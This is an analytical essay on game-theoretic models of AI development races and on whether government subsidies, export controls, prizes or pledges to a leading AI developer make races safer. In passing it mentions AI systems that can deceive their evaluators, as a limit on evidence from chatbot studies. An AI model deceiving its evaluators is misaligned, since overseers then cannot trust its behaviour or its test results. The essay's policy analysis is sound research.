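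All these figures generously assume that the leader uses its entire lead for safety. In the model a narrow win is worth as much as a wide one, so the leader has no other use for its lead. A real company may prefer to finish well ahead, or to use extra compute to serve more customers. Suppose it used only a quarter of its subsidy for safety, the same share of the lead that goes to safety in Amodei's 2025 example. A subsidy of 0.2 would then lower the average risk from 67 to 62 per cent, instead of to 47 per cent. The model can therefore show that a self-interested leader might use state backing for safety, but we can't use it to predict whether a particular leader will.

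### A rival that takes fright

Emery-Xu and colleagues describe two sources of enmity. Some competitors are already enemies, and some prizes are so valuable that losing to anyone would be dangerous. They doubt that the United States would have taken the same risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. They think that even bitter rivals would cut few corners in a race to build the next fighter jet, because the loser would be only slightly worse off.

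A state that backs its leading AI developer can increase enmity both by turning a commercial competitor into an arm of a rival government and by signaling that it thinks the prize is very valuable. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that nuclear powers would rationally see an American superintelligence project as a threat to their existence if they thought it could disable their nuclear deterrents. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) includes a scenario in which Beijing condemns such a project as a severe escalation even though the project never reaches superintelligence.

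In the earlier example, the gap is 0.2 and the enmity is 0.5, so the leader's safety is 0.40. A subsidy of 0.1 would raise it to 0.60 if the rival didn't react. But if the subsidy also raised the rival's enmity to 0.8, the leader's safety would be 0.3 divided by 0.8, or 0.375, which is slightly lower than with no backing, because the gap would have grown by 50 per cent and the enmity by 60 per cent. Backing makes the leader safer only if it increases the gap by a larger proportion than it increases the rival's enmity. In this example, an enmity of 0.75 would exactly cancel the gain.

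This makes the initial level of enmity important. The scale stops at 1, so a rival that starts at 0.9 has little room to become more hostile, and almost any real increase in the lead will help. A rival that starts at 0.5 can double its enmity. Someone who believes Beijing already regards an American victory as intolerable therefore has a better safety argument for backing than someone who believes Beijing is fairly relaxed about it. (Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success. Even then the leader could afford a safety level equal to its lead, since a rival cannot take fewer than no precautions.)

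The model treats the lead and the rival's enmity as independent, though a wide lead may itself frighten the rival. *The Manhattan Trap* says that a state can avoid a serious risk of war only if its rivals don't understand the technology, don't know about the project, or still think they can win. The last condition requires a close race. The model also doesn't let a losing team attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* expects states to disable rival projects that threaten them, and successful sabotage would shrink the lead that the subsidy paid for.

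With several rivals, the same logic applies, but the leader has to discourage all of them at once. Suppose a domestic competitor is 0.1 behind with an enmity of 0.2, and a foreign one is 0.3 behind with an enmity of 0.9. The leader could discourage the domestic company at a safety level of up to 0.5, but the foreign one only at a level of up to 0.33. A rival that is further behind can therefore limit the leader's precautions more than a closer one, if it is hostile enough. Widening the gap between two American companies would then do nothing for safety unless it also widened the gap with China.

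### A rival with its own sponsor

The rival's government can subsidize its developer too. If it matches half of the subsidy, the gap in the example grows from 0.20 to 0.25 instead of 0.30. If it matches the full subsidy, the two cancel out and the gap stays at 0.20.

| What happens | Gap | Rival's enmity | Leader's safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backing | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Subsidy of 0.1, no reaction | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
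| Subsidy of 0.1, rival frightened | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.375 |
| Subsidy of 0.1, half matched | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Subsidy of 0.1, half matched, rival frightened | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.31 |
| Subsidy of 0.1, fully matched, rival frightened | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.25 |

Matching also makes it easier for fear to cancel the safety benefit. If half the subsidy is matched, enmity only has to rise from 0.5 to 0.625 for the leader to be no safer than it was without backing.

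Governments do follow one another in this way. In *Industrial Policy as Market-Shaping Competition*, Martín Espejo (2026) found that subsidies spread quickly among China, the European Union and the United States from 2009 to 2024, often followed by import restrictions. In an article for the International Monetary Fund, *Industrial Policy Is Adapting to Crises, but Remains Hard to Implement Effectively*, Jakubik, Jaumotte and colleagues (2026) warn of a subsidy arms race that leaves everyone worse off.

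But only the extra spending that American backing provokes from a rival should count against that backing. By Martín Espejo's count, more than four fifths of Chinese subsidy measures between 2009 and 2016 already went to strategic technologies, compared with about a third of American ones. To the extent that Beijing would pay for AI whatever Washington did, its spending is already part of D. Neither study measures the extra spending for AI.

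Jakubik and colleagues also cast some doubt on g. They report that subsidies to firms raise investment lastingly, but that the effects on productivity and output fade quickly and can reverse after a few years, though a short race might be over by then. They also find that industrial policy mostly helps sectors that were already competitive, which is mildly encouraging for a state that wants to back a front-runner.

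### Prizes and pledges

Instead of paying the leader in advance, the sponsor could promise a reward, such as an exclusive government contract, to whichever company finishes first. Suppose the reward is worth half as much as success itself. In the example, the second team would then gain one and a half times as much by overtaking, but staying behind would be worth the same as before. To keep it from overtaking, the leader would have to cut its safety from 0.4 to 0.3. The leader's own chance at the reward wouldn't change its choice, since it already wants the highest safety at which it can win. The same public money can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on whether the state gives it to the leader in advance or promises it to the winner.

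A pledge to share the winnings works in the opposite direction. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds one to Armstrong and colleagues' model. Under a windfall clause, every competitor promises to give part of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. The winner keeps less, so losing matters less, which has the same effect as a fall in enmity. Suppose the companies pledge half their winnings and regard the donation as 40 per cent as bad as a disaster. By Bova and colleagues' formula, an enmity of 0.5 falls to about 0.31, and with a gap of 0.2 the leader's safety rises from 0.40 to 0.64. That is slightly more than the 0.60 it would reach with the subsidy of 0.1 if the rival did not react.

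A sponsor could make such a pledge a condition of its backing, which might offset some of the fear that the backing causes, but the pledge would be hard to make credible. Bova and colleagues find that companies would often gain by signing and would rarely want to withdraw after learning who was ahead. They also acknowledge that a company with winnings that large might be powerful enough to disrupt any legal attempt to collect them.

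### What naming a champion reveals

Armstrong and colleagues' most surprising result is that the risk of disaster can rise as teams know more about capabilities, including their own. In one example, two teams have an enmity of 1 and µ is 2, so capability counts for more than in the earlier examples. The risk is zero if neither team knows any team's capability, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if each knows both teams' capabilities.

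A team that knows neither side's capability has an even chance of winning. Cutting its precautions slightly would raise that chance a little, but not by enough to justify the added risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks. With these numbers, a team with a capability of 1 chooses a safety level of only 0.5. But a weak team wins only when its competitor is weaker still, which limits the danger. When both teams know both capabilities, two strong teams with similar capabilities will both cut their precautions, and close races are more common than races between two weak teams.

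A government that names a national champion tells the other developers who it thinks is ahead, and the announced budget gives them some idea of g. If the resulting lead is plainly too large to close, the news may reduce risk-taking, because a rival that knows it can't win has no reason to be reckless. If the lead is small, the announcement could do harm even before the money arrives. Measured leads in late 2026 were small, at least among models on the market.

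The result holds only under some conditions. Armstrong and colleagues found that open information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and ability matters little. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck, so that the team with the best score is only more likely to win. They found that open information was more dangerous than private information only when small advantages nearly settled the race. In their main illustration, open information is safer until a score advantage of 0.1 gives a team about a 65 per cent chance of winning.

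Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping to persuade the Americans that they were too far behind to compete. The US Air Force believed something similar, and the United States raced to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By the same reasoning, a government that exaggerates its champion's lead may provoke a rival that an honest figure would have discouraged. They chose the case to illustrate their model, so it isn't a test of the model.

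In 2026, knowledge of AI developers' capabilities is closer to the open case than the secret one, since anyone can compare published models on public benchmarks. Naming a champion may therefore reveal less about capabilities than about the government's intentions, and so affect the rival's enmity more than its estimate of the gap. The exception is models that companies keep private. Secrecy about those also has drawbacks that the racing model leaves out. Armstrong and colleagues note that it can prevent the trust needed for agreements, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* objects that it would make public debate about the dangers harder.

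### Where the assumptions matter

The teams in this model choose their safety level only once. Real developers can wait, catch up or change their minds, as they can in 2026 models such as *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Adding time to the model can also reverse the rule that a wider lead is always safer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), two states learn gradually about a risky technology and decide when to use it. If the state that is behind is only moderately hostile, or has little chance, it waits unless it catches up. But if it is very hostile and not far behind, it uses the technology despite the danger, and the shared risk falls if it catches up.

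This is a serious problem for the safety argument because the dangerous case is a hostile rival close behind, which is how many American officials see China. A subsidy could then increase the danger if it turned a tie into a modest lead, but reduce it if it put the leader out of reach. The simple formula can't show this because it predicts that any increase in the lead will help.

Armstrong and colleagues also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption by making the risk depend on the loser's precautions too, as it would if both sides tested dangerous systems during the race. The risk then rises, partly because each side gets less of the benefit of its own caution. Backing one developer does little to prevent accidents in its rival's laboratories. With an enmity of 1, the rival in the simple model takes no precautions, however large the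 subsidy.

Capability is fixed in both models. Emery-Xu and colleagues defend this by saying that such races are usually too short for a state to increase its military budget greatly. If they are right, a sponsor that waits until the race is close may spend most of its money too late, and g will be smaller than its budget suggests. If the money lowers the price of compute, we also have to ask how the developer will use that compute, a question the simple subsidy avoids.

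The model's most important assumption may be that safety trades one for one with speed. If every team's precautions slowed it only half as much, the leader's safety would be 2D/e, and in the example it would rise from 0.4 to 0.8, as if the lead had doubled. A state could try to bring this about by funding and publishing safety research, without choosing a developer to back or giving a rival a new reason to be afraid. Faster racing might offset some of the benefit, however. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, labs race faster when safety research becomes more productive, and lose between 26 and 34 per cent of the gain.

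Customers may already pay for some of this safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models businesses that build products on an AI model and bear costs when it is unsafe, so they will pay its developer more for a safer one. Competition among those businesses generally increases the developer's spending on safety. If the effect is strong, a careful front-runner loses less ground than Armstrong and colleagues assume, and needs less help from a state. But the analysis leaves out catastrophic risk, and a business has little reason to pay extra to prevent a disaster that would mostly harm people other than its customers.

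## A model of cheaper compute for one developer

A developer that gets cheaper compute still decides how to use it. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) includes that decision in a race model, and is the closest formal study of whether a government should back one AI developer. The three researchers ask how a government, or anyone else who can change the price of compute, could make a race safer by doing so. Cloud companies already charge some developers less than others, and Jensen and colleagues cite Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as an example.

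### How the model works

Each developer buys compute and splits it between performance and safety, according to two formulas:

p = B × x^β

s = A × y^α ÷ p^θ

The first gives the system's performance, p, from the compute spent on performance, x. The second gives its safety, s, from the compute spent on safety, y. B and A measure how good the developer is at each kind of work. The exponents β and α measure how quickly results grow with compute. If an exponent is 0.5, four times the compute gives twice the result. Jensen and colleagues chose this form because experiments had shown that neural network performance grows with compute in roughly this way. They had less evidence for safety, though some benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

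Safety, s, is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, so an s of 4 means odds of 4 to 1, or an 80 per cent chance of no disaster. The exponent θ measures how strongly safety trades off against performance. If θ is 0, a more capable system is no harder to make safe. If θ is 2, doubling performance divides s by four. θ can also be negative, meaning that safety and performance improve together, for instance if customers refuse to buy unsafe self-driving cars.

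Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer doubles all its compute. The extra safety compute multiplies the odds of avoiding a disaster by 1.41, but performance also rises by a factor of 1.41. If θ is 2, the rise in performance halves the odds, leaving them at 0.71 times their original level. A developer with odds of 5 to 1 would fall to about 3.5 to 1, and its chance of avoiding a disaster would fall from 83 to 78 per cent. If θ is 0.5, the same doubling multiplies the odds by 1.19, making the developer slightly safer. With θ at 2, a developer that doubles its performance compute needs four times as much safety compute to stay as safe as it was.

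A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, so one that performs twice as well as its only rival wins two times in three. The winner gets a prize worth 1, but if there is a disaster, nobody gets the prize and every developer loses d. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, including one that loses the race, while in the other version only the winner can.

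In this model, unlike Armstrong and colleagues', the weaker developer always has some chance of winning. The leader can therefore always improve its odds slightly, and it is never so far ahead that it can take more care over safety without lowering them.

### What a discount does

Jensen and colleagues first assume that every developer pays the same price for compute. If the developers are identical, cheaper compute makes the race more dangerous when θ is larger than α/β and safer when θ is smaller. Public supercomputers and new power lines, which lower costs for a whole industry, therefore help safety only if the trade-off is mild (θ < α/β).

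Their second claim matters most for state backing. A low enough price of compute for one developer, but not for its rivals, can bring the chance of a safe outcome arbitrarily close to certainty. Once the rivals are practically unable to compete, the favoured developer gains little from more performance and can spend its cheap compute on safety. The result requires that the developers lose something in a disaster (d must be above 0). But safety may fall before the price gets that low, because a modest discount lets the developer buy more performance while its rivals can still compete.

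The table applies the model's equations to one set of values. Jensen and colleagues did not publish these figures. There are two identical developers, α and β are 0.5, θ is 2, a disaster costs each developer a tenth of the prize, and either can cause one. (A is 10, B is 1, and the full price of compute is 1.)

| Price of compute | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| Full price for both | 11.5% |
| Half price for one | 12.3% |
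| A tenth of the price for one | 13.1% |
| A hundredth of the price for one | 11.7% |
| A thousandth of the price for one | 9.4% |
| Half price for both | 13.5% |
| Double price for both | 9.7% |
| Double price for one | 10.4% |

With these values, a 99 per cent discount still leaves the race slightly more dangerous than no discount at all. Even at a thousandth of the price, the favoured developer loses about one race in nine. Doubling the price for both developers reduces the danger almost as much as that 99.9 per cent discount, at no cost to the state. Other values would move the turning point, and with a mild trade-off there may be no dip in safety. But "sufficiently low" can mean a far bigger discount than any government is likely to offer.

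In both the second and last rows, one developer pays half as much as the other. The state can do this by halving the leader's price, which raises the risk, or by doubling the rival's, which lowers it. This supports the view that export controls suit the safety argument better than subsidies do, though the model does not account for a rival becoming more hostile or starting to make its own chips.

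### Who should get a moderate subsidy

A state that can't make compute almost free has to decide whom to help, if anyone. Jensen and colleagues model two developers, one of which gets twice as much performance from the same compute. They compare halving the price of compute for the stronger developer, the weaker one, both, or neither.

If the trade-off is moderately steep, it is better to give the discount to the stronger developer. This eases some of the competitive pressure on it and makes it more willing to spend on safety. Giving the discount to the weaker developer narrows the gap between them, and both cut corners on safety.

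If the trade-off is steeper still, every half-price discount lowers safety, so it is best to help nobody. Helping the stronger developer does less harm than helping the weaker one or both. People who think alignment gets much harder as systems improve are in effect assuming that θ is high. They have the most reason to want a front-runner to slow down, but in this model they also have the most reason to oppose a moderate subsidy, which is a problem for the case for state backing.

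When θ is low, which developer should get the discount depends on who can cause a disaster. If any developer can, the weaker one should get it. Both developers are willing to spend on safety in this case, and a wider gap would lead the weaker one to spend less. If only the winner can cause a disaster, the stronger developer should get the discount as long as θ is above −1, which includes every case where performance makes safety harder.

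So the choice depends on a number that nobody knows. Jensen and colleagues' evidence for a mild trade-off is a 2022 study by Anthropic researchers, in which helpful and harmless language models improved at similar rates as they grew. The study tested chatbots, so it is weak evidence about systems that can deceive their evaluators.

### Why backing the careful developer can backfire

A state might instead back the developer that cares most about safety. Jensen and colleagues look at two ways one developer can be more careful than another, and in both, backing the more careful one is often the wrong choice.

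A developer might be careful because it thinks safety is hard to achieve. In the paper's example, one developer knows the true value of A, and its rival believes that A is higher and that safety is therefore easier to achieve. If the rival thinks safety is trivially easy, the state should back the careful developer, but only when the winner is the only developer that can cause a disaster. If the rival is only somewhat overconfident, backing the rival can be safer.

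A developer might also be more careful because it would lose more in a disaster. In that case, Jensen and colleagues find that under many conditions the state should back the less careful developer. The less careful developer reacts more strongly to competition, so if its rival gets a discount on compute, it cuts its safety spending to keep up, and the careful developer may not be able to make up the difference. If the less careful developer gets the discount instead, it is under less pressure to cut safety, and the careful one won't sacrifice as much safety to catch up.

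There are exceptions. If any developer can cause a disaster, backing the careful one is the better choice only when θ is fairly high and other conditions help, such as safety being cheap to produce or compute being expensive. Jensen and colleagues also note that the problem would not arise with a developer that cared only about safety, but all the developers they model want to win.

This weakens the argument that a state should put a company like Anthropic in the lead because it is more careful than its rivals. The state would also need to know how those rivals will respond. Amodei's Race to the Top depends on rivals copying the leader's good practices, but in this model they take more risks. The model doesn't let developers copy each other's safety work, so it can't show which response is more likely.

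### A sponsor that wants performance

Jensen and colleagues note that their second claim assumes developers value performance only because it helps them win. If developers also value performance for itself, for example because they want advanced AI sooner even without a competitor, the claim is no longer strictly true.

More safety compute can leave the chance of disaster unchanged. Suppose θ is 2 and a developer already has enough safety compute that its odds of safety are 100 divided by the square of its performance. It has no rivals, compute for performance is free, and it wants the most capable system it can get without a disaster. If it chooses a performance of 5, its chance of avoiding a disaster is 80 per cent, so it can expect 4 units of working performance. If it chooses 10, the chance is 50 per cent and it can expect 5 units. If it chooses 20, the chance is 20 per cent and it can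 expect 4 again. It therefore chooses 10 and accepts a 50 per cent chance of disaster. Sixteen times as much safety compute would raise its odds of safety fourfold at any given performance, but it would then choose a performance of 20, and the chance of disaster would still be 50 per cent.

A real developer would stop earlier, because compute costs money and a disaster would harm it more than losing the system would. But having no rival does not make this developer safe, and cheaper compute mostly makes its system more capable.

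The US government shows signs of being this kind of sponsor. The White House's *AI Action Plan* website describes the country as "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". A January 2026 Pentagon memo, quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, told commanders that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That month the Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, ordered the leaders of its priority AI projects to demonstrate progress to two of its most senior officials every month. These demonstrations can show what a system can do, but they are a poor test of whether it is safe.

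The memo was about how quickly the armed forces adopt AI, which is not quite the same as how quickly a company should train its next model. If a government wants performance but provides cheap compute and asks for nothing in return, the developer still decides how to use it according to its own goals. The government's goals start to matter when the government pays for performance, for instance by renewing contracts with whichever company improves fastest. A developer that sells access to its models also earns more from better ones, so the caveat applies to some extent even without state backing.

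On the other hand, a government is responsible for the whole country, so a disaster should be far worse for it than for any company. A sponsor that passed this concern on to its developer would make the race safer. In the example in the table, if each developer's loss from a disaster equalled the value of the prize, instead of a tenth of it, the risk would be 7.4 per cent instead of 11.5. But a state that promises to cover a developer's losses after a disaster lowers d, so the developer spends less on safety.

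### How firm the results are

Jensen and colleagues could not solve their model with algebra, so they use a computer program to look for an equilibrium. The program starts from a guess at each developer's spending and repeatedly works out each one's best response to the others. To test a claim, they run the program at many points across a chosen range of values for the exponents and other quantities, and accept the claim if it holds at every point. They describe the results as robust observations, not mathematical proofs, and a counterexample could lie between the points they tested.

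The model has only one period, in which developers make all their choices at once, so a front-runner can't build up a lead, see that the lead is secure, and then slow down. Developers also can't enter or leave the race. This matters for the second claim, in which the rivals become practically unable to compete but carry on anyway. If they could leave, a smaller subsidy might be enough to make the race safe. If cheap compute attracted new competitors, even a large subsidy might not be enough.

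*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If the same total is split among more firms, a larger share of it goes to speed, so the race gets faster and the risk of catastrophe rises. Firms expect to gain from achieving artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks) until their number passes a critical level, after which they expect to lose on average but race anyway. Dziuda explains in an article by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

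Giving each firm more resources always speeds up the race in their model. When there are fewer firms than the critical number, the extra resources can still make the race safer, because firms use some of them for safety, but above that number they make it more dangerous. Dziuda suggests that governments limit the number of competitors and then support the ones that remain. So a government would need to know whether its industry is above or below the critical number before it offered anyone cheap compute, and mergers might have to come before subsidies.

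*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* illustrates how much the number of labs might matter. Its model differs in letting each lab keep its own compute when another joins, instead of dividing a fixed total. In its main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two racing labs, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four. The 75 per cent figure is an assumption on which the others depend, so the differences between the figures are more informative than their levels. Subsidising one of three labs doesn't create a two-way race unless another lab drops out.

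Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also see a use for a government AI project that puts safety ahead of speed, since private firms may respond by becoming more cautious. A government that says speed wins is a very different sponsor. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* points out that their model, like Jensen and colleagues', is limited because firms decide once and for all.

### Paying for safety instead of size

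Jensen and colleagues leave conditional support to future work, suggesting a study of contracts in which a developer commits to a certain level of safety in return for cheaper compute. In their model, the sponsor knows everything about the developers but can't control how they divide their compute between safety and performance, because the same chips serve both purposes.

In the table's example, halving the price of all of one developer's compute raised the risk from 11.5 to 12.3 per cent. A contract that halved the price of its safety compute alone would lower the risk to 10.6 per cent. If both developers got that discount, the risk would be 9.7 per cent, the same as if the state had doubled the price of all compute. IFP's proposal that CAISI subsidise compute for alignment teams is roughly this kind of discount. It works only if the sponsor can check that the chips are used for safety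 work, though some research, such as training a model to follow instructions, improves both safety and performance.

A sponsor could also reward a developer's behaviour instead of subsidising its purchases. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) compares this kind of reward with punishment. In its model, teams race in pairs over many rounds. Safe teams pay for precautions and move at a speed of 1, while unsafe teams save the money and move faster. If an unsafe team wins, it may lose everything it has gained in a disaster. Teams tend to copy more successful teams, so the most profitable behaviour spreads.

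*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), which uses an earlier version of the same group's model, found that whether anyone needs to intervene depends on the risk. If unsafe teams move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones and the race is short, teams choose safety on their own when the chance of disaster is above 78 per cent. Below 33 per cent, the extra speed is worth the risk for everyone. Between those levels, all the teams would be better off if they were all safe, but they gradually become unsafe.

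In the 2021 paper, safe teams can slow down an unsafe competitor or reward a safe one by speeding it up, but either action also slows the team that takes it. Rewards help only if the other team gains more speed than the rewarding team loses. For example, if a reward adds 1 to another team's speed and takes 0.5 from the giver's, Han and colleagues' formula lowers the level of risk at which safe teams can compete with unsafe ones from 78 to 67 per cent. Teams that give rewards never become common, because a safe team that gives none does better. But they help safe behaviour spread while they last.

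Punishment usually works better in the middle range, and it can work even when it hurts the punisher as much as the target. But when the risk is low, strong punishment can suppress fast development that would have been good for everyone. Rewards don't have this problem, so Han and colleagues favour them when nobody yet knows how dangerous a technology is, and favour punishment when people can tell early that the danger is high.

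All these rewards come from competitors, and Han and colleagues leave incentives from institutions to later work. A state might do better in one respect, because it isn't in the race and loses no speed by paying. Safe teams also couldn't leave the rewarding to one another. If giving the reward in the example didn't slow the giver, the same formula would put the threshold at 56 per cent. The harder part for a state is finding out which developers are being safe. In the model every team can see what its competitor did in the previous round, whereas a government would need inspectors and tests, and the authority to stop paying a developer that failed them.

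## Two 2026 models of competitors that can slow down

Developers in Jensen and colleagues' model can't slow down once they see that they are ahead. The economists Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia University removed that limit in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026). They ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them. They think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

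### A frontier and a safety threshold

Each firm chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) and can change it at any moment. Its capability is the sum of its past speeds, so a year of racing adds one unit, and we can measure both capability and leads in years. A safety threshold, the level of capability that alignment research and public institutions can handle at the time, rises at a constant rate, g, between 0 and 1. If g is 0.5, the threshold rises as much in two years as a racing firm's capability does in one.

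There is no danger as long as the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the risk stays the same or grows as the firm moves further above the threshold. A pause doesn't end the danger immediately, because an existing model remains too capable until the threshold rises to its level. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's.

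Suppose a year of racing by one firm raises its own profits by 65 per cent and cuts its rival's by 22 per cent, so that both firms' profits grow by 28 per cent if both race. Suppose also g is 0.5 and the risk is the same anywhere above the threshold. By Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, if that risk is below about 12 per cent a year, the firms race, and no equilibrium keeps them both at the threshold for good. If it is above about 22 per cent, holding to the threshold is an equilibrium and constant racing is not. Between those figures, holding to the threshold and constant racing are both equilibria.

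The lower cut-off is (1 − g)(α − β) and the upper one is (1 − g)α. Here α is the rate at which a firm's own capability raises its profits, β is the rate at which its rival's capability lowers them (0.5 and 0.25 in the example), and 1 − g is the extra speed a firm gets by racing. The lower cut-off comes from comparing both firms racing with both holding back. The upper one applies to a firm whose rival will race regardless. That firm loses more by holding back, since its own growth slows while its rival's progress keeps reducing its profits, so only a larger risk will make it slow down.

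In the middle range, both firms would earn more if both held back, but neither can bring that about alone. In one of the paper's examples, a leader at the threshold has a small lead, and its choice depends only on what it expects its rival to do. If it expects the rival to stop racing once the two are level, it slows down and both stay safe from then on. If it expects the rival to keep racing, it races too, because slowing down until the rival draws level would earn it about 1.5 per cent less than racing immediately.

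In the equilibrium where firms hold back, they follow what Fudenberg and Koh call the pacing strategy. The follower always races, and the leader may run to a chosen distance above the threshold before pausing. A leader below the threshold races up to it, and a leader at the threshold advances at rate g. If the follower catches a paused leader before safety does, both firms pause until safety catches up.

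If the risk builds up gradually, a leader already above the threshold may race further before pausing, because a short run adds little danger and the extra capability raises its profits throughout the pause. If the risk jumps to its full level as soon as a firm crosses the threshold, the leader either pauses at once or never does. If safety is very far behind, the leader races forever under either kind of risk, because the wait would be too long and too dangerous to be worth it.

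### How long a lead lasts

In the model, a leader one year ahead of a racing follower can pause for one year before the follower catches up. If g is 0.5, safety advances by half a year's worth of capability in that time. A leader that starts 0.75 years above the threshold is therefore still 0.25 years above it when the follower catches up. To close the whole gap alone, it would have to pause for 0.75 ÷ 0.5 = 1.5 years, which requires a 1.5-year lead. With a one-year lead, it depends on the follower to join the pause for the last six months.

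The same lead lasts longer for a leader at the threshold. It can keep advancing at half speed, so the follower gains only six months on it each year and takes two years to close a one-year lead.

The model does not include a government, but the same sum shows how different kinds of state backing would change the leader's position. Each kind of backing in the table is worth half a year, except in the last row, where the state speeds up safety research instead. All figures except g are in years.

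| Backing | Lead | Distance above threshold | g | Pause needed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Leader pushed further ahead | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Rival held back | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Faster safety research | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |

Once the leader is above the threshold, pushing it further ahead makes its position worse. Six more months of capability add six months to its lead but a year to the pause it needs, because safety advances half as fast as a racing firm's capability. Below the threshold, the leader can gain capability without adding danger, so a state that wants to buy time for safety does better to back a developer early.

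At this rate, a leader that paused with a three-month lead would gain six weeks' worth of safety progress. Three months was roughly the gap between the best open-weight model and the best closed ones in December 2026. But nobody has measured g or knows where the threshold is. The model also assumes that safety advances at the same speed whether or not the leader pauses. When Anthropic paused some training in 2026, it moved staff to safeguards and security, which should have raised g for a while, so a pause of that kind gains more safety progress than this calculation gives.

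### Why a wider lead can make a leader less willing to pause

A leader that has time to pause may not want to. In their proof that the pacing strategy is an equilibrium, Fudenberg and Koh show that the leader's chosen speed never falls as its lead widens. A wider lead can therefore make a leader race when it would otherwise have paused, but not the reverse.

In this model, a wider lead makes pausing less attractive compared with racing, because a lead earns money for as long as it lasts. If the leader waits, the follower's progress reduces the leader's profits until the two are level and can hold back together, which takes longer when the lead is wider. If the leader races, the two never draw level, and the relative cost of the follower's progress is the same whatever the gap. The exception is that when the risk is above the upper cut-off, a leader exactly at the threshold stays there however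 far ahead it is.

The result complicates the case for export controls as well as subsidies. Holding the rival back by six months gave the leader in the table enough time to wait for safety, but it also made the leader less inclined to do so. Fudenberg and Koh similarly argue that the follower has a reason to race, because slowing down would make the leader less willing to pause.

Armstrong and colleagues concluded the opposite, that a wider lead makes the leader safer, because in their model a lead matters only as a way to win. A government that cares only about who gets to superintelligence first is closer to the teams in Armstrong's model, though the developer it backs may not be. Fudenberg and Koh also count only lost profits as the cost of a disaster, and note that firms that counted the harm to everyone else would hold back more readily.

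*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that cannot restart once they stop. When two such firms can see each other's progress, they push the frontier at least as far as a monopolist would. This result gives some support to state backing meant to create a single developer, but much less to backing meant to lengthen a lead over a competitor that stays in the race.

### Capabilities that rivals cannot see

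Firms can also keep to the threshold by threatening each other. Each holds back as long as the other does, and races from then on if it sees the other break away. The threat only works if firms can see what their rivals are doing, but AI companies usually have stronger models in-house than the ones they sell.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* adds a fixed lag between building a model and releasing it, and rivals see nothing until the release. A firm that secretly races during the lag gains a lead of 1 − g years for every year it goes unnoticed. With a six-month lag and g at 0.5, its lead is three months. The rival then starts racing too, but it can't go faster than the firm that cheated, so the lead is permanent. The cheating firm earns higher profits until a disaster ends them.

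If the risk is low, firms race at any lag. If it is high enough, they can keep to the threshold at any lag, because racing isn't worth the danger even against a rival that never retaliates. Between these levels, holding back may work only up to some maximum lag. This middle result also requires an upper limit on the risk far above the threshold. Racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, so openness can make restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

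Embedded evaluators could shorten the lag by reporting on models before release, a use Fudenberg and Koh suggest. A state that classified the research of the developer it backs would lengthen the lag. Delay is also harmful in *Racing to Ruin*, where firms that learn late that a rival has stopped play a war of attrition and push the frontier further into danger.

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, openness could make a close race more dangerous, because competitors choose a level of safety once and can use information only to judge whether a gamble is worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh's firms interact repeatedly and can use what they learn to punish a firm that cheats. Openness should therefore help more while competitors are holding back than in the last weeks before a decisive breakthrough.

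### What a month of delay is worth to a racing lab

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the Texas A&M University economist Li Gan, presents a numerical model of a race among three labs. The labs start level, and each chooses a constant share of its compute to devote to capability research. The race starts with AI that can automate AI engineering and ends with AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. In the model, greater capability and faster progress both increase the danger. Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later AI model safer. At the assumed rate, a year of it cuts the danger at each later level of capability to about 36 per cent of what it would have been.

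A lab that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. Each month of head start multiplies its odds against a rival by about 1.08, and a year multiplies them by 2.5. A lab that is a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins 55 per cent of the time.

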